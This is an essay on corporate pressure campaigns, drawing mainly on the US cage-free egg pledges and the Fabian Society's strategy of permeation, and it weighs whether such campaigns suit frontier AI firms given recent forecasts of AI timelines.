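# Corporate pressure campaigns on concentrated industries, and whether they fit frontier AI

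## What a corporate pressure campaign is

A corporate pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a named company change a practice by threatening its reputation, sales, relations with staff or standing with investors. Campaigners have used the method on food, clothing and tobacco companies and, more recently, on the firms that build the most capable AI systems. Scholars sometimes call it private politics, because campaigners press the company directly instead of going through government.

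Pressure campaigns are most promising in concentrated industries, where a few firms hold most of the market, because a handful of decisions can then change what the whole industry does. Only a small number of companies (frontier AI firms) train AI models at or near the highest current capability. People disagree about whether pressure campaigns therefore suit these firms better than slower political work. The answer depends partly on what counts as winning, since a company can promise a change and never make it, or make it and later reverse it.

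Suppose an advocacy group wants a supermarket chain to stop selling eggs from caged hens. The supermarket is the target, the company the campaign presses. It is normal for the target to own no hens. *Tactics In Practice*, a guide from Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, says that egg producers typically won't switch housing unless the companies that buy from them require it, so a campaign against one large buyer can reach many farms at once. The ask is the specific change the group demands, in this case that the supermarket sell only cage-free eggs, which come from hens that live in barns or outdoors without cages. If the supermarket publicly agrees, its promise is called a commitment, or pledge, and usually has a deadline.

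Fulfilment means that the company has done everything it promised. A supermarket whose eggs are 90% cage-free on the due date has made progress but has not fulfilled its commitment. How easy fulfilment is to judge depends on the ask. A cage-free pledge covers only cages, while the Better Chicken Commitment, a 2016 welfare standard for meat chickens, has five parts: more space, better housing, less cruel slaughter, slower-growing breeds and third-party checks. A company that meets only three or four of these has not fulfilled the commitment.

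### How a campaign runs

Most campaigns start in private. The Humane League, an American animal-protection group, described its sequence to Animal Charity Evaluators (2014). Animal Charity Evaluators has since archived the report as below its current standards, but it is still useful as a description of method. The group first contacts the company, tells the managers that they have fallen behind on an issue and rely on a practice the public does not support, and offers to settle the matter quietly in return for a commitment.

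Negotiation may follow, and the campaign may go no further. The Humane Society of the United States, which ran its own programme, was in active discussion with around 100 major food companies at a time. Josh Balk, who spoke for the programme, credited the vast majority of its victories to friendly talks with executives, shareholder resolutions and work with investors, and he counted only four larger campaigns in ten years. Public fights can therefore be a small part of the activity. They probably still help the quieter work, because a manager who has watched a competitor go through one has a reason to answer the next letter.

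If the company refuses or ignores the request, the group goes public. The Humane League would post a petition and build a website, often with a video tying the company to the practice, and send both to the company's leadership and staff to show them that people were responding. Once the petition had enough signatures, the group approached journalists and, if the target was a food manufacturer, the retailers that stocked its products. Around the same time, it contacted investors and other businesses, and volunteers handed out leaflets to customers outside the company's locations. Other campaigns add street protests or paid advertisements.

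Undercover footage, which an investigator films inside a supplier's farm or factory, embarrasses a food company and also gives it a commercial reason to care, because Animal Charity Evaluators point to evidence that links media coverage of such investigations to lower demand for animal products. Shareholder motions let campaigners press a company as part owners. The Humane Society had bought stock in virtually every major publicly traded food company, which Balk said let it keep working with companies that had no interest in talking. Each of these steps raises the campaign cost, which is what the company loses by holding out. The company weighs that against the concession cost of granting the ask.

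If the campaign succeeds, the company then announces a pledge, sometimes jointly with the advocacy group, and the group calls off its public actions. The announced deadline deserves some suspicion. Faunalytics notes that many companies pick their dates under campaign pressure, or copy other companies' benchmark year, without working out how long the change will take. More than 1,000 cage-free pledges around the world fell due in 2025, which suggests that many companies did not base their deadlines on studies of their own supply chains.

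The last stage, monitoring, is the least visible. Advocacy groups check a company's website and annual reports, ask its suppliers whether they deliver what the company says it buys, or rely on outside audits. They then publish report cards that name the companies behind schedule. Much of this monitoring starts from what the company itself reports. Faunalytics, for example, treats a cage-free pledge as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs comply. Animal Charity Evaluators warned in 2014 that companies might stop issuing updates and that advocates might struggle to verify the ones they did issue.

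### Boycotts, lawsuits, lobbying and the slow alternative

A consumer boycott works only if enough shoppers withhold their money. A pressure campaign may threaten a boycott, but it targets a few executives and can succeed before any shopper switches brands. Animal Charity Evaluators judged most campaigns against cages and crates significantly more efficient than persuading individual consumers to buy only cage-free eggs, partly because American food labels are so confusing that even willing shoppers must first learn to read them.

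In a pressure campaign, campaigners try to get a voluntary promise from one company, which a later chief executive can drop. Lawsuits and lobbying can produce binding results. A company that loses a lawsuit has to obey the court, but campaigners can sue only over violations of existing law, and many practices they oppose are legal. Lobbyists ask legislators or officials to write new rules, which bind every firm in the market, including those no campaigner has contacted.

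Real cases mix all of these. A Humane World for Animals case study, summarised by Faunalytics, attributes American progress on cage-free eggs to corporate campaigns combined with undercover investigations, new state laws and litigation. Balk told Animal Charity Evaluators that laws and company policies influence each other, since lawmakers look at company policies when they weigh a ban and companies watch pending laws. This makes a campaign's effect hard to isolate. If a retailer drops caged eggs two years after a petition and one year after a state bans them, either could have caused the change. Animal Charity Evaluators guessed that campaigns bring a company's policy forward by one to ten years, but said it had no direct evidence for this.

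The slow alternative to a pressure campaign is permeation, the strategy of the Fabian Society, a British socialist group founded in 1884. Its members spread their ideas among officials, parties and experts so that policy would change gradually, through people who already held power or soon would. Permeation has no specific target or deadline, and it can take decades.

### Three clocks

People who call pressure campaigns fast usually mean that the time from launch to promise is short, and it can be. In 2014 The Humane League said that its campaigns lasted a few months at most and that it had never failed to win a commitment from a company it had publicly targeted. The group reported this record itself and chose its own targets, and the campaigns concerned cages and crates, which much of the public already found cruel. Balk said his own negotiations took from several weeks to several years.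 A less popular demand took longer. By 2010 at the latest, another group, Compassion Over Killing, was publicly calling on Dunkin' Donuts to offer dairy-free milk and vegan doughnuts at all its locations. The chain announced almond milk in 2014.

Companies take longer to fulfil a promise than to make one. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took 6.57 years on average to fulfil their cage-free commitments, according to Humane League data cited by Faunalytics. That average includes only companies that finished, so it understates the time for the group as a whole. Companies that signed the Better Chicken Commitment gave themselves between three and seven years. Some of the delay is physical, because farmers have to build barns and slower-growing chickens need more feed and land.

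A third interval runs from fulfilment to law, which protects a change from later cost-cutting. But the law can come first. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, before most of the world's cage-free pledges existed, though it still allows larger "enriched" cages. Ten US states have banned battery cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both, while many companies were still working towards their deadlines. A company's policy can also help the case for a law before anyone has checked whether the company follows it. In October 2014 an opinion article in *The New York Times* argued that New Jersey should ban gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine pregnant sows, and cited the policies of McDonald's, Burger King and the pork producer Smithfield in support.

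### Why the clocks matter for AI

Six or seven years is tolerable for an egg campaign, but it may be longer than the time available for one on AI. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

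Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave it access to internal information. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

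They then extrapolated the trend in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", roughly an AI system's judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the new speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026. The results differ by more than a year, and all the methods are weakened by their heavy reliance on recent evidence from one company. Outsiders also cannot fully check the central estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

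Much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047. Beating the 90th percentile is in one respect easier than beating top experts, so the disagreement with the AI Futures Project is even wider than the dates suggest.

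One of the survey's forecasts already looks too low. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. This is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates, though forecasters who underestimated 18 months of progress could still be right about 25 years.

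Evidence from Google, a second frontier firm, is mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, records "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, with some components automated and humans still involved. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

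If a campaign began in December 2026, won a promise in three months and then took as long to see it fulfilled as restaurant campaigns did on average, it would finish in the autumn of 2033. On the experts' median forecast, that would leave years to spare, with time to pass a law as well. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, it would be about six years too late. The comparison is a little unfair to AI campaigns, because some of their demands don't require building anything, as new barns do. A firm can publish a safety document or delay a release within weeks if it wants to. But a quick promise with a distant deadline, which is what food campaigns usually win, could achieve very little in AI.

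There are broadly three views on what to do. One is to press the frontier firms directly, because there are so few of them and nothing else works fast enough. Another is to work through law and politics, because only binding rules hold every firm to a change once public attention has moved on, and a promise won in a hurry is easy to abandon. The third is more pessimistic about campaigns themselves. A supermarket can stop selling caged eggs and still be a supermarket, but the most important demands in AI would require a firm to slow or stop the work its whole value depends on. A firm with that much to lose may choose to endure the bad publicity.

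## The case for pressing a few dominant firms

The belief that activists can move a whole industry through a few companies comes mostly from the US campaigns for cage-free eggs. Lewis Bollard, who oversaw farm animal welfare grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), called them "a major and unusual success story" in his April 2017 article *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* He counted more than 200 American companies that had pledged since early 2015 to stop using eggs from caged hens, including all of the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would cover about 225 million hens, or 70% of the non-organic flock. Earlier pledges had covered less than 5%.

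By 2014 Congress had refused to pass a bill that would have given hens larger cages, even though both the Humane Society of the United States and the egg producers' trade association backed it. Two years later most of the country's biggest food companies had promised to use only cage-free eggs, a much bigger change than the bill would have required.

Advocates could focus on a few firms because food retailing had consolidated. According to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), which summarises a history by Shane Hamilton of the University of York, the four largest US food retailers have raised their share of the market from 13% to 33% since 1990. A larger retailer has more reputation to lose, and each promise it makes covers more hens.

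Aaron Ross of The Humane League came to the method from the more confrontational end of the movement. He told Hamilton's story in two remarks, that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming" and that the radical thing to do was sometimes to "put on a suit and go meet with an executive". On this view, a small group with one clear demand and a believable threat can win concessions from company leaders in months that legislators won't grant in years, and its chances are better when there are fewer companies to persuade.

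### Fourteen months

In late 2014 the main American farm-animal groups ended their other campaigns to focus on eggs. It was the first time most of the major groups had agreed to concentrate on a single issue. Until then, a company might have heard from several groups that each wanted something different. Four of the groups (The Humane League, Mercy for Animals, the Humane Society and the American branch of Compassion in World Farming) later shared $3 million in Open Philanthropy grants for the egg campaigns.

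Campaigners started with the caterers that run canteens for universities and other institutions. Students ran a "Kick Sodexo off Campus" campaign, and more than 130,000 people signed a Humane League petition against the company. Sodexo's American arm made its pledge in February 2015. *Corporate Campaigns for Animal Welfare* (Capriati, 2018), a report for the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, lists the dates of the main pledges that followed.

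| Month | Caterers and restaurants | Grocers | Food manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Sodexo USA | | |
| April 2015 | Aramark | | |
| September 2015 | McDonald's | | |
| October 2015 | Starbucks | | |
| November 2015 | Taco Bell | | |
| December 2015 | Dunkin' Donuts | Costco | Nestlé |
| January 2016 | Wendy's | | ConAgra |
| February 2016 | Burger King | Trader Joe's | |
| March 2016 | Chick-fil-A | Kroger, Albertsons, SuperValu | PepsiCo, Kraft Heinz |
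| April 2016 | | Walmart | |

Walmart followed Sodexo by fourteen months and McDonald's by only seven. The dates are less orderly than Bollard's account, in which caterers moved first, followed by fast food, manufacturers and then grocers. From December 2015 all the segments after caterers were moving at once, and Compass Group, the largest caterer, appears on Capriati's list only in September 2016.

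Bollard calls McDonald's the "critical domino". Many multinationals already used cage-free eggs in Britain. When McDonald's put its British chief executive in charge of global operations, British advocates contacted him. Within months of the company's cage-free pledge, its American rivals began to follow.

Costco held out for about half a year. In August 2015 its chief executive said that the pressure had been going on for two or three months, that Costco was probably already the country's largest seller of cage-free eggs, and that it was "not prepared" to set a date for selling only those. The Humane Society released footage from a farm that supplied the company, which led a shareholder to seek a vote on animal-welfare reporting. Campaigners also built a website with a button for phoning Costco to complain. In December the company pledged to go cage-free.

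Campaigners then used each pledge to get the next. The Humane League had put up a billboard in sight of Kroger's headquarters in Cincinnati and collected 30,000 signatures. It had also been emailing Chick-fil-A about competitors' pledges, and had mentioned its interest in starting a campaign there. News of Kroger's pledge came out on 6 March 2016. The League emailed the news to Chick-fil-A on 8 March, and Chick-fil-A announced its own pledge the next day.

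The same approach worked internationally. Later in 2016 the League wrote to Sodexo's American arm with a list of food companies that had made worldwide pledges. The letter led to a meeting, an introduction to the global headquarters, and a commitment covering every country where Sodexo operates.

### Negotiators and confronters

A company targeted by these campaigns usually heard from two kinds of campaigner. One kind, which included groups such as Compassion in World Farming, built relationships with decision-makers. Every year, advocates held sessions, some lasting days, to help food buyers write and carry out cage-free policies. They bought advertisements in trade papers such as *Supermarket News* to praise companies that had changed and to let their competitors know. They also filed "laudatory" shareholder proposals to thank companies for their work on animal welfare.

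The Humane League was more often the one to confront companies. In the hardest cases, the movement went beyond petitions and protests to buy television advertisements and recruit celebrities, including Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling, who wrote letters to companies. Bollard says that in many cases a company committed after advocates showed it their campaign plan, so they never had to carry it out.

Subway's 2017 pledge on meat chickens suggests that confrontation can win earlier deadlines. While the League was leafleting outside its restaurants and protesting at its headquarters, Subway told potential franchisees that it planned to change its chicken policy over ten years. The League had not responded well to the plan, although Subway said other animal groups it worked with had. Later that year Subway agreed to a 2024 deadline, about three years sooner than it had planned.

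Capriati concludes that campaigns need both roles. That is plausible, since a threat is more useful when the company can concede to a more reasonable group. It is hard to test, though, because the big campaigns nearly always had both. Capriati's sources disagreed about whether another group would have taken the confrontational role if the League had not existed. The roles also overlap, as when the Humane Society, which generally preferred friendly talks, released the Costco footage.

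### Buyers, and a great many of them

The companies in the table were overwhelmingly buyers of eggs rather than producers. Egg production is concentrated too, with the 40 largest American producers owning almost the entire flock, according to Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, but campaigners mostly targeted the buyers instead.

Campaigners had a good reason to press companies that bought eggs rather than egg producers. Cages were central to a producer's business, while eggs were only one of McDonald's ingredients. Bollard (2019), in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?*, put the cost of conversion to the egg industry at $7 billion to $9.5 billion. The companies that made the pledges could expect to pay more for eggs, but they did not have to raise the capital to build new barns. There were exceptions to this approach. In 2016 the League negotiated directly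 with United Egg Producers, the American farmers' cooperative, which promised to stop killing male chicks by 2020 or as soon as an alternative was available and affordable. That condition is a much wider loophole than any in a typical cage-free pledge.

Campaigners also needed more than a handful of buyers. Many of the famous early names were restaurants, but retailers account for 81% of the eggs that the American pledges cover. Bollard found that the eight largest buyers reporting publicly on their progress used about 105 million hens, a third of the national flock. The next 50 buyers added only 70 million. After the leaders in each segment had pledged, campaigners still had many smaller companies to persuade.

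They worked through it for a decade. The American total had passed 300 companies by the end of 2017, and by August 2019 advocates had won more than 800 further pledges abroad. In June 2025 Bollard and Buckland counted over 2,700 companies worldwide. Open Philanthropy's case study gave over 3,400 two months later, presumably because it used different counting rules. Much of the foreign expansion ran through the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that The Humane League founded in 2016 to train and fund campaigners elsewhere. By mid-2025 it had 96 member groups covering 68 countries.

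A cascade can move quickly among companies that watch each other closely, as it did in the seven months after McDonald's. But the rest of the campaign took about eight years, so anyone borrowing the method can expect much more work than a single cascade when the industry is only fairly concentrated.

### Whether the campaigns caused the pledges

Capriati assembled the best public evidence that advocates helped bring about the cage-free pledges, rather than taking credit for a change that was already coming. Advocates, journalists and senior executives at two companies that had pledged gave matching accounts of what happened. Taco Bell, Dunkin' Donuts, Kraft Heinz and others announced their pledges jointly with advocacy groups, which they would have had little reason to do if the groups had been irrelevant. Costco refused on the record and then changed its mind under pressure.

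Capriati's most interesting evidence is the lack of response to Burger King's 2012 pledge to use only cage-free eggs by 2017. Advocacy groups were busy with gestation crates at the time, and no other major company followed until they came back to eggs. If companies simply copied each other, Burger King's pledge should have started the cascade of pledges three years before it actually began.

This is suggestive, but it is a single episode, which Capriati lists as two separate pieces of evidence. Burger King is also smaller than McDonald's, so other companies may have had less reason to follow it. And other things changed when the campaigns resumed. During the quiet years, the Humane Society and the egg producers were jointly asking Congress for larger cages, so a cautious company had good reason to wait for the outcome. On 1 January 2015, a few weeks before Sodexo's pledge, California began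 enforcing a law that required more space for every hen whose eggs were sold in the state. Any of this could account for part of the timing.

A report from March 2015 also counts against the idea that cages would have disappeared anyway. Bollard has pointed out that the report, published by a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills, largely endorsed "enriched" cages as an alternative to cage-free barns. Six months later McDonald's promised to go cage-free. Without the campaigns, the American industry might well have spent its money on enriched cages.

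The weak point in Capriati's case is its sources. The account of the wave relies largely on Bollard's writing for Open Philanthropy, which funded the campaigns and also donated to Founders Pledge. Capriati discloses this and reports finding no other public account of the campaigns' effectiveness. To examine The Humane League more closely, Capriati drew six cases at random from the League's own list of its accomplishments, so the sample could not include a failure. Bollard was the only outside referee available, and the League said that the companies it had fought were unlikely to vouch for it. Some of the key evidence, including the emails to Chick-fil-A, is confidential.

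Capriati's estimates are suitably modest, crediting the League with bringing Chick-fil-A's pledge forward by one year and no policy forward by more than a year and a half. Open Philanthropy estimated five years for the campaigns as a whole, which it considered conservative. The two estimates are compatible because the League was one of several groups and could be responsible for only part of the total.

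Bollard was confident that the pledges would not have happened without advocates, but he was less sure how much his own foundation had contributed. He wrote that after the first companies had pledged, a large part of the later success, and perhaps all of it, may have been bound to follow. The foundation's large grants arrived at the start of 2016, after Sodexo, Aramark, McDonald's, Starbucks and Costco had pledged.

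In a later statistical study, Mendez and Peacock found strong evidence that cage-free commitments change how hens are housed, but in Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* they place only moderate confidence in the findings. Both worked at The Humane League when they planned the study. Almost everyone who has examined these campaigns closely has some tie to the people who ran or funded them. That doesn't make them wrong, and several have readily pointed out weaknesses in their own work, but a study by someone with no stake in the answer would be welcome.

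### What a dollar bought

Advocates often cite one figure for how cheap all this was. Saulius Šimčikas calculated it in 2019 for the research group Rethink Priorities, and the headline result is in the title: Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*. The estimate covers pledges on eggs and on chicken meat that all charities won in all countries from 2005 to 2018. The formula is short:

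(chickens affected per year × follow-through rate × mean years of impact) ÷ cost

The follow-through rate is the share of pledged chickens that will get the promised conditions. Mean years of impact is the average time a pledge makes a difference before a new law, a bankruptcy or a change in the market makes it irrelevant. For meat chickens, which live about six weeks, Šimčikas also converts the number of birds into years of life.

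Each input is a range that Šimčikas was 90% confident contained the truth. For eggs, he estimated that pledges should affect 240 million to 390 million hens a year, not counting hens that would have been cage-free anyway. He expected companies to follow through for 48% to 84% of those hens, and the effect to last 4 to 36 years. The egg campaigns had cost $36 million to $84 million, including undercover investigations. Rough middle values give about 50 years of hen life affected per dollar (310 million hens × 2/3 × 15 years ÷ $60 million).

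The follow-through rate was a guess about the future, because most of the pledges were not due until 2025. For eggs, this guess affects the result less than the estimate of years of impact does. Moving from the top of the follow-through range to the bottom cuts the result by a little under half, whereas the range for years of impact spans a factor of nine. The guess matters much more for chicken meat, where Šimčikas put follow-through anywhere between 1% and 94%, with an average of 24%, so the true value of those campaigns could be close to nothing. Capriati had assumed 60% for eggs and 30% for meat.

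These rates also assume that advocates would spend little more on making companies keep their word. But Šimčikas expected them to spend a lot, and acknowledged that the estimate therefore describes campaigns "in a potential future that will probably not exist". Compassion in World Farming estimated that winning a pledge accounts for only half the total cost of getting it implemented. If that is right, the cost per pledge doubles and the estimated cost-effectiveness halves, though companies would presumably also keep more of their pledges.

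The estimates depend even more on which past costs are counted. In 2016, Bollard roughly estimated that each dollar spent on the American campaigns spared about 250 hens from a year in a cage. When he added the cost of the 2008 ballot campaign in California and of every undercover egg investigation in the country, the estimate fell to 38 hens.

Two versions of the Šimčikas estimate are cited. Bollard quoted 12 to 160 years affected per dollar, which covers egg campaigns alone, while the range of 9 to 120 also includes chicken-meat campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?* mistakenly gives the lower range as years of hen life. In both versions, a year "affected" is a year in different housing, and the estimate does not measure how much better that housing is. Capriati put the chance that the League's policies do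 more harm than good at 5% to 10%, partly because some studies found that more hens die in cage-free barns.

Even so, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Šimčikas estimated that campaigns affected more than one year of chicken life per dollar. The figure is an average over past campaigns, and further spending may well achieve less per dollar, since advocates probably chose the easiest companies first.

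The campaigns also involved few people. Bollard says fewer than 50 full-time advocates won the American pledges of 2015 to 2017. Bollard and Buckland put the worldwide number over the following years at "fewer than a thousand full-time advocates" and credit them with sparing over 300 million hens from cages, although state laws account for part of that total. Wayne Hsiung, an activist who originally opposed the cage-free campaigns, now calls them "likely the most successful campaign in animal rights history" for their influence on the industry.

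A count of full-time staff leaves out volunteers, who can be numerous. Open Cages in Poland had 22 employees when Šimčikas looked into it, and one of its staff estimated that volunteers contributed the equivalent of another 15 to 61 full-time workers. A movement that wants to copy the campaigns also needs people who will stand outside a restaurant on a Saturday, and it can't get them with money alone.

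### Copying the method for AI

In 2023 Jamie Harris, who had studied the histories of several social movements, argued that people worried about AI should put pressure on a few dominant firms. Harris based the argument partly on the record of campaigns over eggs and partly on the success of similar pressure for otherwise unrelated causes. For example, opponents of the death penalty had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and campaigners had probably hurried Starbucks and other chains into Fair Trade certification.

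Harris thought AI safety had research institutes that advised governments and companies, and new protest groups such as PauseAI, but nothing in between. The protest groups were still tiny. One British petition on AI had 38 signatures, while one from The Humane League's British branch had nearly 375,000. Harris wanted to fill the gap with an organisation with permanent staff that picked particular companies, negotiated with them first, and embarrassed them if they refused. Since AI safety had money and animal advocacy had experienced campaigners, Harris suggested that AI groups pay to borrow those campaigners.

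In some ways AI looks better suited to corporate campaigns than the egg industry was. There are fewer frontier firms than egg buyers, and they watch each other at least as closely. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* judges that corporate campaigns probably work best where a few retailers dominate and compete on reputation, where the public already cares, and where the demand is simple and easy to audit. In 2023, AI most obviously fell short on the last condition. "No cages" is easy to understand, but asking a firm to have its models audited leaves open who does the audit and what counts as passing, and Harris conceded that the best demands were still uncertain.

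The other difference is that campaigners against cages rarely had to confront the producer, whereas a frontier AI firm is the producer. Harris proposed looking for firms with more to lose in their other businesses. Evidence from the American anti-abortion movement suggested that boycotting everything a company sells may work better than boycotting one product across all companies. Microsoft might therefore be more vulnerable to a boycott over its chatbot than a specialist like OpenAI would be over ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, Google, with its advertisers and billions of users, should be an easier target today than Anthropic, which sells little besides AI.

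## The case for law and patient political work

The Fabian Society, founded in London in 1884, waited 61 years for a Labour government with a majority in Parliament. It had 40 members in 1885, and two years later it still ran on about £40 a year. At the 1945 election, 229 of its members won seats, and Labour won on a manifesto written by a Fabian, Michael Young, according to the history in LittleSis' *Fabian Society*. The new government set up the National Health Service, which has survived every change of government since.

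People who prefer law to corporate promises can point to that durability. They can also argue that quick wins usually depend on slow work others did earlier, and that a company's concession may take the place of a law that would have achieved more.

### What permeation involved

George Bernard Shaw, the playwright and early member of the Fabian Society, wrote in 1896 that the Society put pressure on "existing forces", whatever a party called itself, and supported any action that tended towards socialism and democracy. Downing quotes this in *Permeating politics* as the Fabian theory of permeation. The historian Mark Bevir shows in *Varieties of Permeation* that the leading Fabians disagreed about what permeation meant in practice.

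Sidney Webb, a civil servant who became the Society's main strategist, thought experts could persuade those who governed. He told a colleague that nothing happened in England without the agreement of "a small intellectual yet practical class" in London, which he estimated at under 2,000 people. This is also an argument from concentration, though Webb wanted to advise these people, whereas a modern campaigner might embarrass them. Shaw expected nothing from the Liberal Party's leaders. He wanted Fabians to work inside Liberal organisations to draw the radical, mostly working-class members out into a new socialist party.

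Day to day, the two versions looked much alike. Shaw recalled in *The Fabian Society* (1892) that from 1888 the Society told members to join their local Liberal and Radical Association, or the Conservative one if they preferred, along with the nearest Radical club and co-operative store. There they proposed resolutions or, preferably, got the parliamentary candidate to propose them. They then arranged friendly coverage for him in the *Star*, a popular London newspaper whose assistant editor was on their side.

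Webb explained the purpose of the resolutions in a letter about John Morley, the Liberal MP for Newcastle. Morley had said he sympathised with socialist aims but could not take up social questions because his constituents weren't interested. Webb wanted local party meetings to pass resolutions on those questions, and expected Morley to act once they did. A petition can likewise help a sympathetic manager inside a food company to act by showing that people are interested.

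The method worked best in London's local government. Sidney Webb sat on the London County Council from 1892 to 1910, and Cole's *Beatrice and Sidney Webb* (1955) describes how he used a law that let counties raise money for technical education. He persuaded the national government to interpret "technical" to include every subject except ancient Greek and theology. He also persuaded his colleagues to support 500 scholarships a year for bright primary pupils, then pointed out that London had almost no secondary schools for them to attend, so the council had to build some. Cole wrote the book for the Society's own biography series and is sympathetic to Webb, but the claim that the council built schools is easier to check than a claim about influence.

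The Fabians did worse in national politics. Shaw thought permeation had plainly succeeded because the Liberal programme of 1891 was much more advanced than that of 1887. But the Liberals took office in 1892 and failed to carry out the programme. Egg campaigners would meet the same gap between promise and fulfilment a century later.

Shaw had already told a Fabian conference that year that the game was "played out". Webb had coaxed one Liberal MP into agreeing that he shared the socialists' aims, but when asked to act on them, the MP decided he was not a socialist. In 1893 Shaw and Webb publicly attacked the government and called for a trade-union party with £30,000 and 50 candidates. Some Liberal members resigned from the Society, and ministers who had been friendly took offence. Animal advocates later avoided this problem by having some groups negotiate while others protested, whereas the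 Fabians had tried to do both under one name.

### How much the Fabians caused

For a long time most historians accepted the Fabians' view of themselves as the group that gave British socialism its foothold. Eric Hobsbawm and Alan McBriar led a challenge to this view in the later twentieth century. They argued that the Independent Labour Party (ILP), founded in 1893, took its strategy from Marxists in the labour movement, and that the Labour Party grew out of the ILP and the trade unions, which the Fabians had ignored or even opposed.

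Bevir thinks both sides treat the Society as more united than it was. Webb opposed an independent workers' party, but Shaw and most of the early Fabians wanted one, and two members of the Society founded the movement's Manchester branch. On this account, some Fabians helped create the Labour Party, though partly by giving up on the Liberals whom Webb was trying to permeate.

The 229 MPs are limited evidence of the society's influence. They made up more than half of Labour's MPs in 1945, but if ambitious Labour politicians routinely joined the society, the figure would be the same whether or not it changed their minds. Two world wars and the growth of the unions also contributed greatly to the result.

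The better evidence of Fabian influence concerns particular ideas. Clement Attlee, who led the 1945 government, wrote in his preface to Cole's pamphlet that the welfare state was implicit in the 1909 minority report on the Poor Law, which Sidney and Beatrice Webb drafted when most people still accepted the principles it attacked. Attlee was a Fabian himself, but he thought the Webbs overestimated "skilful wire pulling" and undervalued propagandists. It seems fair to credit the Fabians with a large part in some laws and institutions, and a much smaller part in bringing to power the party that passed many of them.

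### Companies that never promised anything

Bollard and Buckland found that by mid-2025 the grocer Albertsons and the hotel chain Marriott were still publishing their progress on eggs but had quietly removed the promise to reach 100% cage-free. A ban on selling caged eggs covers these companies regardless of who runs them, and it also covers new chains that have never made a promise. Kroger blamed slow customer demand for missing its cage-free target, yet it sells only cage-free eggs in the seven states that require it.

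A law can also change which choices are profitable for a company. When Bollard and Buckland checked prices at Target in Chicago, the cheapest dozen caged eggs cost $2.99 and the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold a cage-free dozen for $2.99. They found the same pattern at every other chain they checked. Cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen. Bollard and Buckland's explanation is that supermarkets charge a higher margin to shoppers who will pay extra for cage-free eggs, and can't do this when all eggs have to be cage-free. A supermarket that goes cage-free alone gives up that margin and may lose customers to a cheaper rival. A ban prevents rivals from undercutting it with caged eggs.

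The statistical evidence for this argument is weaker than one might expect. In the Rethink Priorities study, Mendez and Peacock followed 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 and estimated that each new corporate pledge raised a country's share of cage-free hens by 0.035 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, the 16 pledges Canadian companies made in 2017 would have raised the country's share by more than half a percentage point, or nearly 147,000 hens. The study estimated that an extra year under a cage-free law added 0.04 points, but could not distinguish this effect from zero.

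Taken literally, the estimate implies that a year under a cage law has about the same effect as one company's pledge. But the study also compared countries, and those that had a law throughout the period had a cage-free share about 61 percentage points higher than those that never had one. This second figure surely overstates the effect of the laws, since countries that ban cages are often countries where shoppers already disliked them. Mendez and Peacock advise caution about it because their data contained little variation in how long countries had been under a law. With one estimate near zero and the other near 61 points, the study doesn't establish how well cage laws work.

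### The years before the fourteen months

The wave of American pledges in 2015 and 2016 followed decades of work by others. Animal advocates had learned how to run corporate campaigns from Animal Rights International, whose fight against cosmetics testing began to get results in the late 1970s. By 1989 many large cosmetics companies had stopped testing on animals. The European ban on battery cages, agreed in 1999, gave multinational food companies a reason to learn how to buy eggs produced without them.

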